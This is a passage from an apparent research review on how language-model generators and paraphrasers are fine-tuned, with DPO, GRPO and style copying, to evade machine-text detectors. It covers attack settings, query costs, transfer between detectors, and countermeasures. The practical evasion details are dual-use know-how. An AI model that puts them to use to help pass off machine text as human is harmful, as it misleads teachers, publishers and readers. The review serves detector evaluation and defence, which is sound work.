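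The 0.63 depends heavily on β. In a separate comparison against the same classifier, AUROC was 0.71 at β = 5, 0.62 at β = 0.5 and 0.28 at β = 0.05, where perplexity reached 11.7. The same detector can therefore look slightly weakened or worse than chance, depending on how far the attacker lets the generator drift. A developer who tries only one strict penalty may get a score that reflects the penalty more than the detector.

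The results for the commercial detectors are weaker evidence of the attack's strength, because GPTZero and Winston AI were already performing near chance before the attack. The paper also gives conflicting figures for GPTZero after the attack, 0.57 in one comparison and between 0.06 and 0.16 in another, so these figures should not be used as evidence.

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2025), in *Detection avoidance techniques for large language models*, attacked classifiers that had worked well beforehand. They fine-tuned four small open models on human tweets, trained BERT classifiers to recognise the models' output, and then used reinforcement learning to train the models to evade those classifiers. They were attacking their own classifiers, though they had no product to protect. The reward came from the classifier's raw output, and hand-written rules penalised tricks such as strings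 of special characters.

Schneider and colleagues describe the detection rate as falling from over 90% to below 17%, but the figures are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of machine texts that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On tweets, the average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.09. On news articles, which they tried with one generator, it fell from 0.96 to 0.17. If half of the test texts were machine-written and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, an F1 of 0.09 would mean that it caught about 5% of the machine texts, and 0.17 about 10%. However, the classifiers may have been easy targets. They acknowledge that a BERT classifier can become too closely fitted to one way of generating text, so that almost any change to the generator might confuse it.

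The two teams disagree about how hard such an attack is. Nicks and colleagues call theirs easy and cheap, and put the cost at a few hundred dollars. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2024) wrote in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, an earlier paper on the same tweet experiments, that the process took substantial computing power and careful tuning, and that the risk was still more theoretical than practical. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. DPO has far fewer settings to get wrong than reinforcement learning on raw scores, which gave Nicks and colleagues poor results. If a developer's first training run fails to beat the detector, the cause may be a badly chosen learning rate.

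### The number of queries

To measure the effect of the query budget, Nicks and colleagues trained five generators on between 1,000 and 100,000 pairs, all with β at 0.5. Each pair takes two queries, one for each text. The detector's AUROC generally fell as the number of pairs grew. Training on 5,000 pairs, which takes 10,000 queries, was enough for meaningful evasion.

The estimate of $150 for that many queries refers to commercial services, but the experiment used OpenAI's free classifier, so it doesn't show that $150 would be enough to evade a good commercial detector. Prices may also have changed. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a list price of about $5,000 for running about 100,000 passages through Pangram. At that rate, 10,000 queries would cost about $500, which is still very little for a company that sells a humanizer.

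A developer pays only for computing time, so it has no good reason to stop at a few thousand examples. It can also repeat the experiment with more queries each time, as Nicks and colleagues did. If the detector's performance is still falling at the largest number of queries, the attack hasn't reached its full strength.

### More rounds, and learning from its own texts

Nicks and colleagues ran a test closer to classroom use by training Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, to write stories that evade Originality.ai. In the first round, the model learned from GPT-4 stories that the researchers had paired using Originality.ai's scores. After about two hours of training, the model could produce useful pairs itself, so the second round used its own stories.

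| Generator | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.94 | 89% |
| After one round | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

The first round caused most of the drop in detection that a teacher would notice. AUROC was still 0.85 after that round, but at a 1% FPR the detector was already missing two-thirds of the AI stories. The second round lowered AUROC by more than the first, yet TPR fell by only another nine points. Lowering the score of a story that is already below the threshold doesn't change TPR, but it lowers AUROC because more human stories then score higher than that story.

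This experiment can't separate the benefit of a second round from the benefit of learning from the model's own texts, because both changed at once. Another experiment compares training data within a single round. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote essays on which the RoBERTa-large classifier had an AUROC of 0.83. Training the model on pairs of its own essays lowered this to 0.26, while training it instead on pairs of ChatGPT's answers to general instructions lowered it to 0.43. A generator's own texts are probably better training material, since they show which of its patterns the detector responds to. But the topics also differed, so some of the gap may come from training on essays.

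The model evaded the classifier when it wrote essays, even though it had never trained on essays or on its own output. An attacker could therefore buy one set of scored texts and reuse it for other models and other kinds of writing.

More rounds don't always help. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, on news articles and scientific abstracts. In each pair, the preferred text was written by a person and the rejected text was the model's own version, written from the same title, so the pairs didn't depend on a detector's score.

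One round on about 7,400 pairs of news articles was enough to cut the MAGE detector's TPR on Llama's text from 99.7% to 5.7%, at a 5% FPR. When the researchers instead chose pairs that differed most in features such as sentence length and vocabulary, the TPR fell to 17.6%. (At a 1% FPR, MAGE had caught only 5.4% of Llama's articles to begin with, so an attack had little left to do.)

For Llama's news articles, a second round of training made little difference against most detectors and partly undid the gain against RADAR. RADAR's macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for human and machine text, fell from 0.94 to 0.79 after one round and rose to 0.87 after two. The second round did help Gemma on scientific abstracts, where MAGE's score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and then to 0.63. The training did not use a detector, so the second round could not correct a model that had become easier to detect.

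### The starting model

Making the generator bigger seems to matter less than one might expect. Nicks and colleagues repeated their attack at β = 0.05 with a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 in place of the 7-billion-weight one. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.26, compared with 0.28 for the smaller model, though the larger model wrote much more fluently. Schneider and colleagues found no clear trend across models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. Their largest model was the most evasive, with an F1 of 0.004, but they had relaxed its grammar rule and trained it with a different optimiser.

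The kind of model can greatly affect whether a detector catches its text. A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Companies train it further to follow instructions, which produces a chat model. Xu and colleagues gave the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B the first sentence of human-written passages to continue. Although the base model had not been trained to evade detection, GPTZero gave its continuations an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. For the chat model, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%.

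This may help explain why GPTZero and Winston AI did so badly on Llama-2's text in 2023, since Llama-2-7B was also a base model. Originality.ai detected that text almost perfectly, though, so text from base models doesn't evade every detector.

Xu and colleagues then turned base models into humanizers. They had GPT-5-nano rewrite 11,757 human passages, and trained a model to recover the human passage from each rewrite. At test time, the model rewrote a machine-written text up to ten times, starting each time from its previous version. GPTZero and Pangram rated the results as increasingly human, while the meaning gradually drifted. The method worked with models from 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Performance improved up to about 4 billion and changed little after that, which suggests that the model only has to paraphrase competently. The method also worked with chat models whose weights can be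 downloaded.

The attack failed on GPT-4.1-nano, which Xu and colleagues could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. After training on the same pairs, the model still paraphrased well, but both detectors still classified its text as machine-written. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI mixes in some training of its own, but they couldn't check.

The failure matters for Pangram's self-attack because Masrour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through the same service. Pangram may have held up partly because the service limits how far customers can change a model's style. The two experiments used different models, training data and versions of Pangram, so this is only a possibility. Pangram's developer could test it fairly cheaply by repeating the attack with an open model of similar ability.

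### How much of the model may change

Even with an open model, an attacker may train only part of it to use less compute. The SHADE experiments in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* compared full fine-tuning with LoRA under several KL penalties. The table shows how many of the 66 texts passed the surrogate detector with up to ten tries per prompt.

| KL penalty | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
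| None | Output degenerated into repeated tokens | 53 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 53 | 0 |

LoRA could beat the detector, but only without a penalty for moving away from the original Llama. With the penalty, the generator's text hardly changed. Penalties of 0.5 and 1 stopped even full fine-tuning from making real progress. Someone who had tried only LoRA with a penalty of 0.10 would have seen the detector catch all 66 texts, and might have concluded that it was very robust.

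LoRA isn't always too weak, however. *StealthRL* used it on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, and after training, the two detectors used in the reward caught almost none of the paraphrases. Pedrotti et al. and Xu et al. also used LoRA successfully. SHADE's difficulty seems to come from its particular combination of LoRA, penalty and training settings.

Training even less of the model does seem to weaken the attack. When Xu and colleagues trained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, Llama's rewrites lost much more of their meaning as they became harder to detect. Qwen's kept more of their meaning but remained far easier to detect than after ordinary training. This suggests that evasion takes more than avoiding a list of suspicious words, since changing the last layer should have been enough for that.

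The LoRA generator trained without a penalty got 20 of 66 texts (30%) past the detector with one try per text, and 53 (80%) with up to ten. If every try had the same 30% chance, ten tries would succeed 97% of the time, so some prompts were evidently much harder than others. A developer should report the results for one try as well as for several.

### What the detector's signal contributed

An attack fine-tunes the generator, which moves its writing away from the text that the detector learned to recognise, and uses the detector's output to steer that movement. Either the fine-tuning itself or the steering could cause evasion. To separate these effects, the developer needs a control generator trained in the same way but without useful information from the detector.

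In *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, Zheng (2026) used DIAL, a system that rewrites Chinese text, to make this kind of comparison. DIAL turns a passage into embeddings, adds random noise to them, and removes the noise in steps to produce a reworded passage. More noise gives a stronger rewrite. DIAL learned mainly from 436,000 pairs of human texts and their machine-written versions, with an extra reward for fooling a BERT-based detector.

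At the strongest setting, 94.6% of 1,000 test passages evaded that detector with the reward and 92.4% without it. One setting lower, the version without the reward did clearly better, at 89.4% against 79.7%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this reversal, because the gap is about twice the expected sampling error at the strongest setting and about six times at the lower one. Each version was trained only once, though, so chance in the training could explain some of the difference. Zheng concludes that the reward mainly improved the quality of the rewrites.

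The detector also influenced the version trained without the reward, so that version isn't a clean control. Zheng had used the same detector to choose the training pairs, keeping only those in which the human text scored below 0.1 and the machine text above 0.9. Both versions therefore learned to turn texts with high detector scores into texts with low ones. The version without the reward also trained for 60,000 steps instead of 100,000. The result shows that the reward added little to evasion when the training pairs had already been selected with the detector, but it doesn't show what DIAL would have achieved without the detector.

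The attack by Pedrotti and colleagues is better evidence that the signal a detector relies on can be unnecessary. They didn't use any of the detectors they tested to score their training pairs, yet after the attack MAGE caught only about one in 17 of Llama's news articles, down from nearly all of them. Binoculars did even worse. Its macro F1 on the same kind of text fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score a detector gets on a balanced test set if it calls every text human.

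In other experiments the training signal clearly mattered. The paraphraser that Wang, Shen and colleagues trained on MAGE's scores evaded MAGE far more often than plain paraphrasing did. Nicks and colleagues' main experiment also had something close to a control. When they did the same training on DetectGPT's scores, the RoBERTa-large classifier's AUROC was 0.87, slightly above where it started, so fine-tuning Llama-2 with DPO was not enough by itself to fool the classifier.

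These results differ too much for a developer to assume how much the signal contributes, so every self-attack needs its own control. For filtered fine-tuning, the control is training on randomly chosen examples, which Pangram's experiment did not include. For DPO, the developer keeps the same pairs but randomly chooses which text in each pair to prefer. For GRPO, the developer shuffles the scores within each group. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the amount of training and the penalty.

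Suppose 40% of the texts from the generator trained to fool the detector evade it. If only 5% of the control's texts do, the attack has exposed weaknesses specific to that detector, and the developer can study the texts to identify them. If 38% of the control's texts also evade it, the detector has a broader problem, because it fails on models that have merely had some extra training, and an attacker could succeed without ever querying it.

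A control is just as important when the attack fails. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the texts from both generators. The attack may have failed because the detector has no weakness that training could find, or because the training didn't make use of the detector's output. The result doesn't show which, so the developer should try a looser penalty, more queries or another model before calling the detector robust. It also helps to run the same attack on an older detector with known weaknesses. If the attack can't beat that one either, it is too weak to show whether the new detector is robust.

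### Making the attack harder

Nicks and colleagues discuss three countermeasures but don't test them. One is for companies to stop customers from fine-tuning their language models. Most students and journalists use these companies' models, so this could limit the quality of evasive text. But the decision belongs to the language model's supplier, not the detector's seller, and OpenAI had already let customers fine-tune its models. The failure with GPT-4.1-nano suggests that a fine-tuning service can still hinder an attacker, but this offers little protection as long as open models with a few billion weights are good enough for the attacker.

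Another option is to restrict the detector to trusted users, such as teachers with a school account, which would make it much harder for an attacker to collect thousands of scores. But this would shut out everyone else with a legitimate reason to check a text, and hurt companies that sell directly to the public. Outside researchers would also need the company's permission to test its claims. Restricting access doesn't rule out an attack on a surrogate. Meng and colleagues needed only 2,000 yes/no answers to build useful surrogates, and a single teacher's account might supply that many.

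The third option is to return only a yes or no. In the attack by Nicks and colleagues, a pair is then useful only if one text passes and the other doesn't. If a share *p* of the generator's texts pass, the share of useful pairs is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When 2% of texts pass, about 4% of pairs are useful, so collecting 5,000 useful pairs takes about 255,000 queries, compared with 10,000 if every pair were useful. At the Pangram prices above, this raises the cost from $500 to nearly $13,000. But the attacker can start with a small batch and use it to improve the generator. Once 20% of texts pass, another 5,000 useful pairs take only about 31,000 queries, which cost about $1,600.

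Hiding the detector's scores also hurts honest users. A teacher who sees only the label "AI" can't tell whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99, which matters when deciding whether to accuse a student. Nicks and colleagues consider this a serious drawback.

Restricting access to a detector or hiding its scores only makes its signal harder to obtain. Neither would have hindered Pedrotti and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, who trained their models with human writing as the target and needed the detectors only to measure the results.

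## Whether evasion carries over to other detectors

A successful attack may exploit a quirk of one detector, or a way of writing that detectors in general misclassify as human. Running the evading texts through other detectors helps distinguish these cases. It also shows whether an attacker who can't query the target could train on a free detector instead.

In *DAMAGE*, Masrour and colleagues scored the trained humanizer's essays only with Pangram's own detector, so the attack doesn't show whether evasion carries over to other detectors. Other researchers have measured this, mostly on detectors anyone can download.

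### Transfer between detectors that work alike

Nicks and colleagues trained a separate Llama-2 generator against each of six free detectors, then scored every generator's text with all six. Two of the detectors are versions of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier. The log-probability detector measures how likely each token is under Llama-2, and the log-rank detector measures how high each token ranks among Llama-2's predictions for the next token. DetectLLM works like DetectGPT, but with ranks instead of probabilities. Each row of the table gives the detectors' AUROCs on one generator's text.

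| Generator trained against | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log probability | Log rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Log rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
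| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Evasion carried over well between similar detectors. The generator trained against DetectGPT also fooled DetectLLM, but RoBERTa-large detected that generator's text slightly better than the original Llama's. No generator lowered the AUROC of all six detectors. Against every generator, at least one of RoBERTa-large and DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.80 or more. Someone could run both, but flagging text whenever either one does would also add false positives.

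The generator trained against the free RoBERTa-large detector cut the AUROC of Originality.ai, a commercial detector, from 0.99 to 0.69. Training against Originality.ai itself lowered it only a little further, to 0.62, so an attacker could achieve most of the reduction without sending the company any text. Nicks and colleagues note that Originality.ai also used a RoBERTa-like model. The generator trained against RoBERTa-large had little effect on Sapling or Winston AI, and GPTZero's AUROC rose. The paper reports an average reduction of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but the figures in its table give half that, nearly all of it from Originality.ai.

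*MASH* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry between kinds of detector. Attacks on trained classifiers carried over to Binoculars, but attacks on Binoculars didn't carry over to the classifiers. The generator trained against log rank is an exception, since it fooled both RoBERTa classifiers.

### Whether harder targets produce better attacks

Nicks and colleagues also claim that the harder a detector is to fool, the better an attack on it transfers. They reason that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a generator that learns to avoid those features evades the others as well. They measure difficulty by the target's AUROC after the attack, and transfer by the median AUROC of the whole set of detectors. The generator trained against the log-probability detector lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.32 and left the median at 0.74. The generator trained against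 the log-rank detector lowered its target's AUROC only to 0.61, but brought the median down to 0.60.

The evidence that generators trained against harder detectors transfer better is thin. The published plot shows five detectors and omits DetectGPT as an outlier. DetectGPT's AUROC fell to 0.47, making it the second-easiest target, yet its generator transferred best. The paper gives this generator a median AUROC of 0.53, but the six figures in the table give 0.57, which is still the lowest. The correlation between difficulty and median AUROC is about −0.9 for the five plotted detectors and −0.6 for all six. Including DetectGPT but leaving out the log-probability detector makes the correlation positive, at about 0.4.

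David and Gervais (2025) provide a second test, with more commercial detectors, in *AuthorMist*. They used GRPO to train six copies of a small Qwen model as paraphrasers, each against one detector. The targets were GPTZero, Originality.ai, Winston AI, Sapling and two free classifiers, OpenAI's and Hello-SimpleAI. Each paraphraser then rewrote 300 machine-written news summaries. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that passed as human for three of the paraphrasers and for a version fine-tuned on the same data without any detector.

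| Scored by | Before rewriting | Trained on GPTZero | Trained on Originality.ai | Trained on OpenAI's classifier | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4 | 92 | 84 | 2 | 82 |
| Originality.ai | 0 | 44 | 94 | 0 | 18 |
| Winston AI | 33 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 89 |
| Sapling | 2 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 58 |
| Hello-SimpleAI | 50 | 82 | 100 | 82 | 81 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 100 | 19 | 93 | 96 | 61 |

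Evasion carried over unevenly, sometimes in only one direction. The paraphraser trained to fool Originality.ai got at least 84% of its texts past each detector, while the one trained to fool GPTZero got only 44% past Originality.ai. OpenAI's classifier had missed every summary before the attack, so a paraphraser could learn little from it. Training to fool it made the text easier for Winston AI to detect.

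These results don't support the claim about difficulty. After the attacks, Originality.ai had an AUROC of 0.80 and OpenAI's classifier had 0.77, each on text from the paraphraser trained to fool it, so by this measure they were about equally hard to fool. But of the six attacks, the one on Originality.ai transferred best and the one on OpenAI's classifier transferred worst.

How well the target detector worked before the attack seems to be a better guide to transfer. In *AuthorMist*, training against any of the four detectors with a starting AUROC of at least 0.95 gave better transfer than training against either of the two that started near 0.6. In the commercial comparison by Nicks and colleagues, the five detectors rank in the same order by starting AUROC as by transfer. This makes sense because a detector that is close to guessing gives the generator little information about what makes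 text look machine-written. The pattern fits the six free detectors less well, since log rank started at only 0.75 and still gave good transfer.

The *AuthorMist* results are weaker evidence of transfer than they first appear. The paraphraser trained against Originality.ai got 84% of texts past GPTZero, but fine-tuning without a detector already got 82% past it, so training against Originality.ai may have added little. The system also wrote eight candidates for each passage and kept the one with the lowest average detector score, but David and Gervais don't specify which detectors they averaged. If they included the detectors used for testing, the system was partly choosing texts for their low scores on those same detectors.

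### StealthRL's held-out detectors

*StealthRL* separates training from testing more clearly. Its paraphraser was trained on scores from RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT, but not from Binoculars or the MAGE detector. It then paraphrased each test text once, without using any detector. The test used about 14,700 machine-written texts from the MAGE benchmark, with thresholds set on 15,300 human texts.

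| Detector | Used in training | TPR before | TPR after plain paraphrase | TPR after StealthRL | AUROC before | AUROC after StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

All TPRs are at a 1% FPR. The attack lowered the mean TPR from 45% to 2.4%, which the paper describes as a catastrophic failure of robustness. But three of the four detectors were already missing most machine text before the attack. Binoculars ran on two versions of GPT-2 instead of the usual Falcon models, which may be one reason its TPR was so low before the attack.

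Binoculars is also a weak test of transfer because, like Fast-DetectGPT, it measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The paraphraser learned to write unpredictable text, which fooled both detectors. The rewrites had an average perplexity of 149 under GPT-2, compared with 27 for the originals. Binoculars' AUROC was 0.06, which means it ranked the texts almost entirely in reverse, so a detector that also flagged unusually unpredictable text might catch many of the rewrites.

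The MAGE result is more informative because MAGE is a trained classifier that worked well beforehand. Its TPR fell from 84.3% to 8.9%, a much larger drop than plain paraphrasing caused. But its AUROC was still 0.89, so most rewrites still scored higher than most human texts. At a 5% FPR, MAGE caught 27% of the rewrites.

Wang and colleagues later ran StealthRL's paraphraser on their own sample of MAGE texts. The MAGE detector caught 98% of the rewrites at a threshold of 0.5, but only 21% at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. They also scored the rewrites with RADAR, which StealthRL hadn't included. At 0.5, RADAR flagged 72% of the original machine texts and 99% of the rewrites, so the attack had made the text easier for RADAR to catch.

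### Changing the training detector

Wang and colleagues call their own attack DEPO. They trained one paraphraser on the MAGE detector's scores and another on RADAR's, and tested both on texts from the RAID benchmark. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed as human.

| Detector | Plain paraphrase, first sample | Trained on MAGE | Plain paraphrase, second sample | Trained on RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
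| MAGE | 0 | 86 | 1 | 19 |
| RADAR | 35 | 65 | 72 | 95 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84 | 99 | 96 | 98 |
| Binoculars | 36 | 85 | 50 | 87 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 27 | 78 | 34 | 84 |

Evading MAGE depended largely on training against it. A paraphraser trained on MAGE's scores got 86% of texts past MAGE, while one trained on RADAR's scores got only 19% past. But the RADAR-trained paraphraser got between 84% and 98% of texts past the three detectors that neither paraphraser had trained on.

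Plain paraphrasing had already got 96% of texts past RoBERTa-large, so we can learn almost nothing about transfer from the 98%. The gains on Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are much larger. However, Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds for these two by maximising the difference between the true and false positive rates, rather than by requiring a low false positive rate. At a threshold strict enough for accusing students, Binoculars might have missed many of the texts anyway.

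Comparisons between the two paraphrasers are also approximate. The RAID samples evidently differed, because RADAR classified 10% of the unaltered machine texts as human in one and 44% in the other. The paraphrasers had also trained on different texts, one on MAGE's and the other on RAID's. But these differences can't easily explain the gap on the MAGE detector, which caught practically every unaltered text in both samples. The paraphraser that did worse against it also had the advantage of training on RAID.

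A detector built for one kind of writing held up better when measured by AUROC. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on peer reviews from a machine learning conference and tested it on reviews from later years. After the MAGE-trained paraphraser rewrote the machine-written reviews, 41% of them passed as human at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 3% before. But the classifier's AUROC was still about 0.99. The attack had lowered the scores of the machine-written reviews, but they still almost always scored higher than human reviews, so lowering the threshold could have restored most of the lost detections.

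### How current the tested detectors are

Neither StealthRL nor DEPO tested a commercial detector. Among the research detectors they used, RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, RADAR from 2023, and Binoculars and the MAGE detector from 2024. Both papers ran Binoculars on GPT-2 models. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* reports that rewriting guided by any one of its detectors made all the others less effective, but it also tested only research detectors.

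Nicks and colleagues used commercial detectors from 2023, and David and Gervais used versions from early 2025. Neither study included Pangram. The companies have since replaced those detectors, so these results are better evidence about how evasion carries over than about how much carryover to expect today.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested StealthRL's released paraphraser against two current products, GPTZero and Pangram. They also tested their own humanizer, which was not trained on any detector's output, and it gave a better trade-off between evasion and preserved meaning. Text from the base models they started with already passed as human on both products, which looks like a shared weakness of current detectors. Nobody appears to have trained a generator on Pangram's scores and then tested it on GPTZero, or the reverse. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* describes an entry in a contest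 that also tests transfer, because it scores texts with detectors the entrants haven't seen.

### A detector based on writing style

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) argues that attacks like these leave a model's writing style largely intact. The paper's detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network trained on texts by many human authors. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, and two texts by the same author should get similar lists even if their subjects differ. StyleDetect then checks how closely a new text resembles 100 samples of machine writing.

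They repeated the DPO attack of Nicks and colleagues on two Mistral models and one Qwen model, which have seven to twelve billion parameters. The models wrote short Reddit comments. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Generators | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
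| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT fooled both it and Binoculars but barely affected StyleDetect. StyleDetect kept an AUROC of 0.96 even when the generator was trained against it. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a single human style. A reward for looking less like a machine doesn't specify which person to imitate, so the generator doesn't arrive at any real person's style.

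StyleDetect had a large advantage in this experiment because its 100 samples came from the same model before the attack. A commercial detector usually doesn't know which model an attacker started from. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether the attack erases the original model's style. The control, SemDetect, used the same 100 samples but compared meaning instead of style. It did much worse, so the samples alone don't explain StyleDetect's success.

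StyleDetect also worked fairly well with samples from a different model when the text was not meant to evade detection. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that covers only FPRs up to 1%, where random guessing scores about 0.5. On text from Mistral-Nemo, StyleDetect scored 0.81 with Mistral-Nemo's own samples and about 0.75 with samples from two Qwen models.

The failed attack on StyleDetect is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. After training against StyleDetect, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had exactly the same average AUROCs as before, so the models may hardly have changed their writing. Rivera Soto and colleagues report only one value of β for this attack, 0.1, and a looser penalty or a second round might have worked. Fast-DetectGPT was also already weak on such short texts before the attack.

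### Copying a particular person's style

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built an attack that does beat StyleDetect. They had a language model paraphrase comments by about 63,000 Reddit users and trained Mistral-7B to recover the originals, using other comments by the same user as a guide to style. This taught it to rewrite machine text in the style of a chosen person.

The researchers then trained a new classifier to recognise their own paraphraser's output. They generated 20 versions of each text and used DPO to train the paraphraser to prefer the version the classifier rated most human over a randomly chosen one. Given a single document, all nine detectors in the final test performed close to chance. None of the nine had supplied the training signal, so the attack transferred to detectors it was not trained against.

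A model may be able to fool a detector by copying an author's style, without any training. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, gave Gemini writing samples from named authors, and its rewrites lowered the median score on QuillBot's detector from 100% to 0%. The researchers didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, or compare the results with those of ordinary rewriting.

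Detection recovered when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged the scores of several documents from the same source, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theory would predict. The table shows the best detector's results on blog posts by newer models, again counting only false positive rates up to 1%.

| Blog posts available | Before rewriting | After the style-copying attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
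| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recovery was much slower on other kinds of writing. With ten documents, the best detector reached only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. The paraphraser had been trained on Reddit, which may be why it imitated blog writing less convincingly.

These documents are only 32 to 128 tokens each. Ten blog posts contain about as much text as one student essay, so several documents may amount to a single assignment. Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried 250 actual essays. The best detector was perfect with three paragraphs when the paraphraser had rewritten the whole essay at once, but reached only 0.74 with five when each paragraph had been rewritten separately.

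A school or an online shop often has many texts by the same person, so averaging detector scores across them is practical. This would be less effective if a student wrote some of the assignments without AI, because those would pull the average towards the human range. The published figures are also for whichever of the nine detectors did best for each attack and number of documents, which a teacher wouldn't know in advance.

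## Whether the evading text is still usable

Training on a detector's score rewards a model only for evading the detector. If the model isn't constrained enough in other ways, the score keeps improving while the text becomes worthless to readers, which researchers call over-optimization. A detector that misses such text has a weakness, but that weakness mostly helps people who don't care how their text reads, such as spammers filling a website.

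Nicks and colleagues trained three Llama-2 generators against GPTZero. The original model's perplexity on human web text was 8.7. It rose to 9.5 with the penalty β set to 5 and to 10.0 with β at 0.5, and the published samples from these two generators read like the openings of real neuroscience abstracts. With the loosest penalty, β = 0.05, perplexity rose to 29.8. That generator's sample also starts as a neuroimaging abstract, but its first sentence shifts to lost British battalions in Singapore and Zener cards.

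### Ratings by GPT-4 and by people

Nicks and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the original Llama with three generators trained against the RoBERTa-large classifier. For each prompt, GPT-4 picked the more fluent and coherent of two continuations, one from the original Llama and one from a trained generator.

| Generator | Classifier's AUROC | Perplexity on human text | GPT-4 preferred it to the original |
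|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 8.7 | – |
| β = 5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

Nicks and colleagues conclude that training with a strong enough penalty improved the text. They don't give the number of comparisons. If it was 1,000, as in their test of two model sizes, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so 52.1% is not a clear preference.

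A β of 0.05 ruined the generator trained against GPTZero but did much less harm to this one. GPT-4 still preferred its text 41% of the time, and a student in a hurry might accept text of that quality. A value of β that keeps the text readable in one attack may therefore not do so in another.

Attacks that lower AUROC equally can produce text of very different quality. Changing the spacing around punctuation lowered the classifier's AUROC to 0.71, as did training the model at β = 5, but GPT-4 preferred the altered text only 13.9% of the time.

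Human raters judged the evading text less favourably than GPT-4 did. Nicks and colleagues had two raters compare each of 182 pairs of short continuations, and the raters chose the original model's text 61% of the time. This test used a different generator, trained against Originality.ai, so it doesn't directly contradict GPT-4's ratings. The two raters agreed on 60% of the pairs, whereas raters choosing independently with the same overall preference would have agreed on 52%. The loss of quality was therefore probably real but hard to notice in a single text, and it was small compared with the drop in Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.62.

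Fluency is also a weak test of whether text is usable, because a rating of fluency alone may not penalise absurd claims. In one published sample, a generator trained against RoBERTa-large wrote that 100% of a university's full-time students live on campus, which it called about 951.7 times the national average of 0.10%. The original Llama's samples include a claim that most bananas in shops aren't bananas.

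### SHADE

*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, by Antonela Tommasel and Juan Manuel Rodriguez, shows most clearly what an evading generator does to its text. For their contest entry, SHADE, they used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, against a surrogate detector. The surrogate was a smaller copy of mdok, one of the best detectors in the 2025 contest, rebuilt on RoBERTa because the original needed too much GPU memory. The surrogate had an F1 score of 99% on the 2025 validation data. Only the KL penalty protected the quality of the text during training.

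SHADE made up to ten attempts at each of the 66 prompts and stopped as soon as a text scored below 0.2. The best generator evaded the surrogate on 98.5% of the prompts this way and on 59.1% with a single attempt. With so few prompts, the true single-attempt rate could be between about 47% and 70%.

The generator's training data may also have included the test prompts. Tommasel and Rodriguez trained on the contest's 2024, 2025 and 2026 datasets, and Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, count 66 topics across those three years. If these are the same 66 used in the test, the generator was trained on every test prompt.

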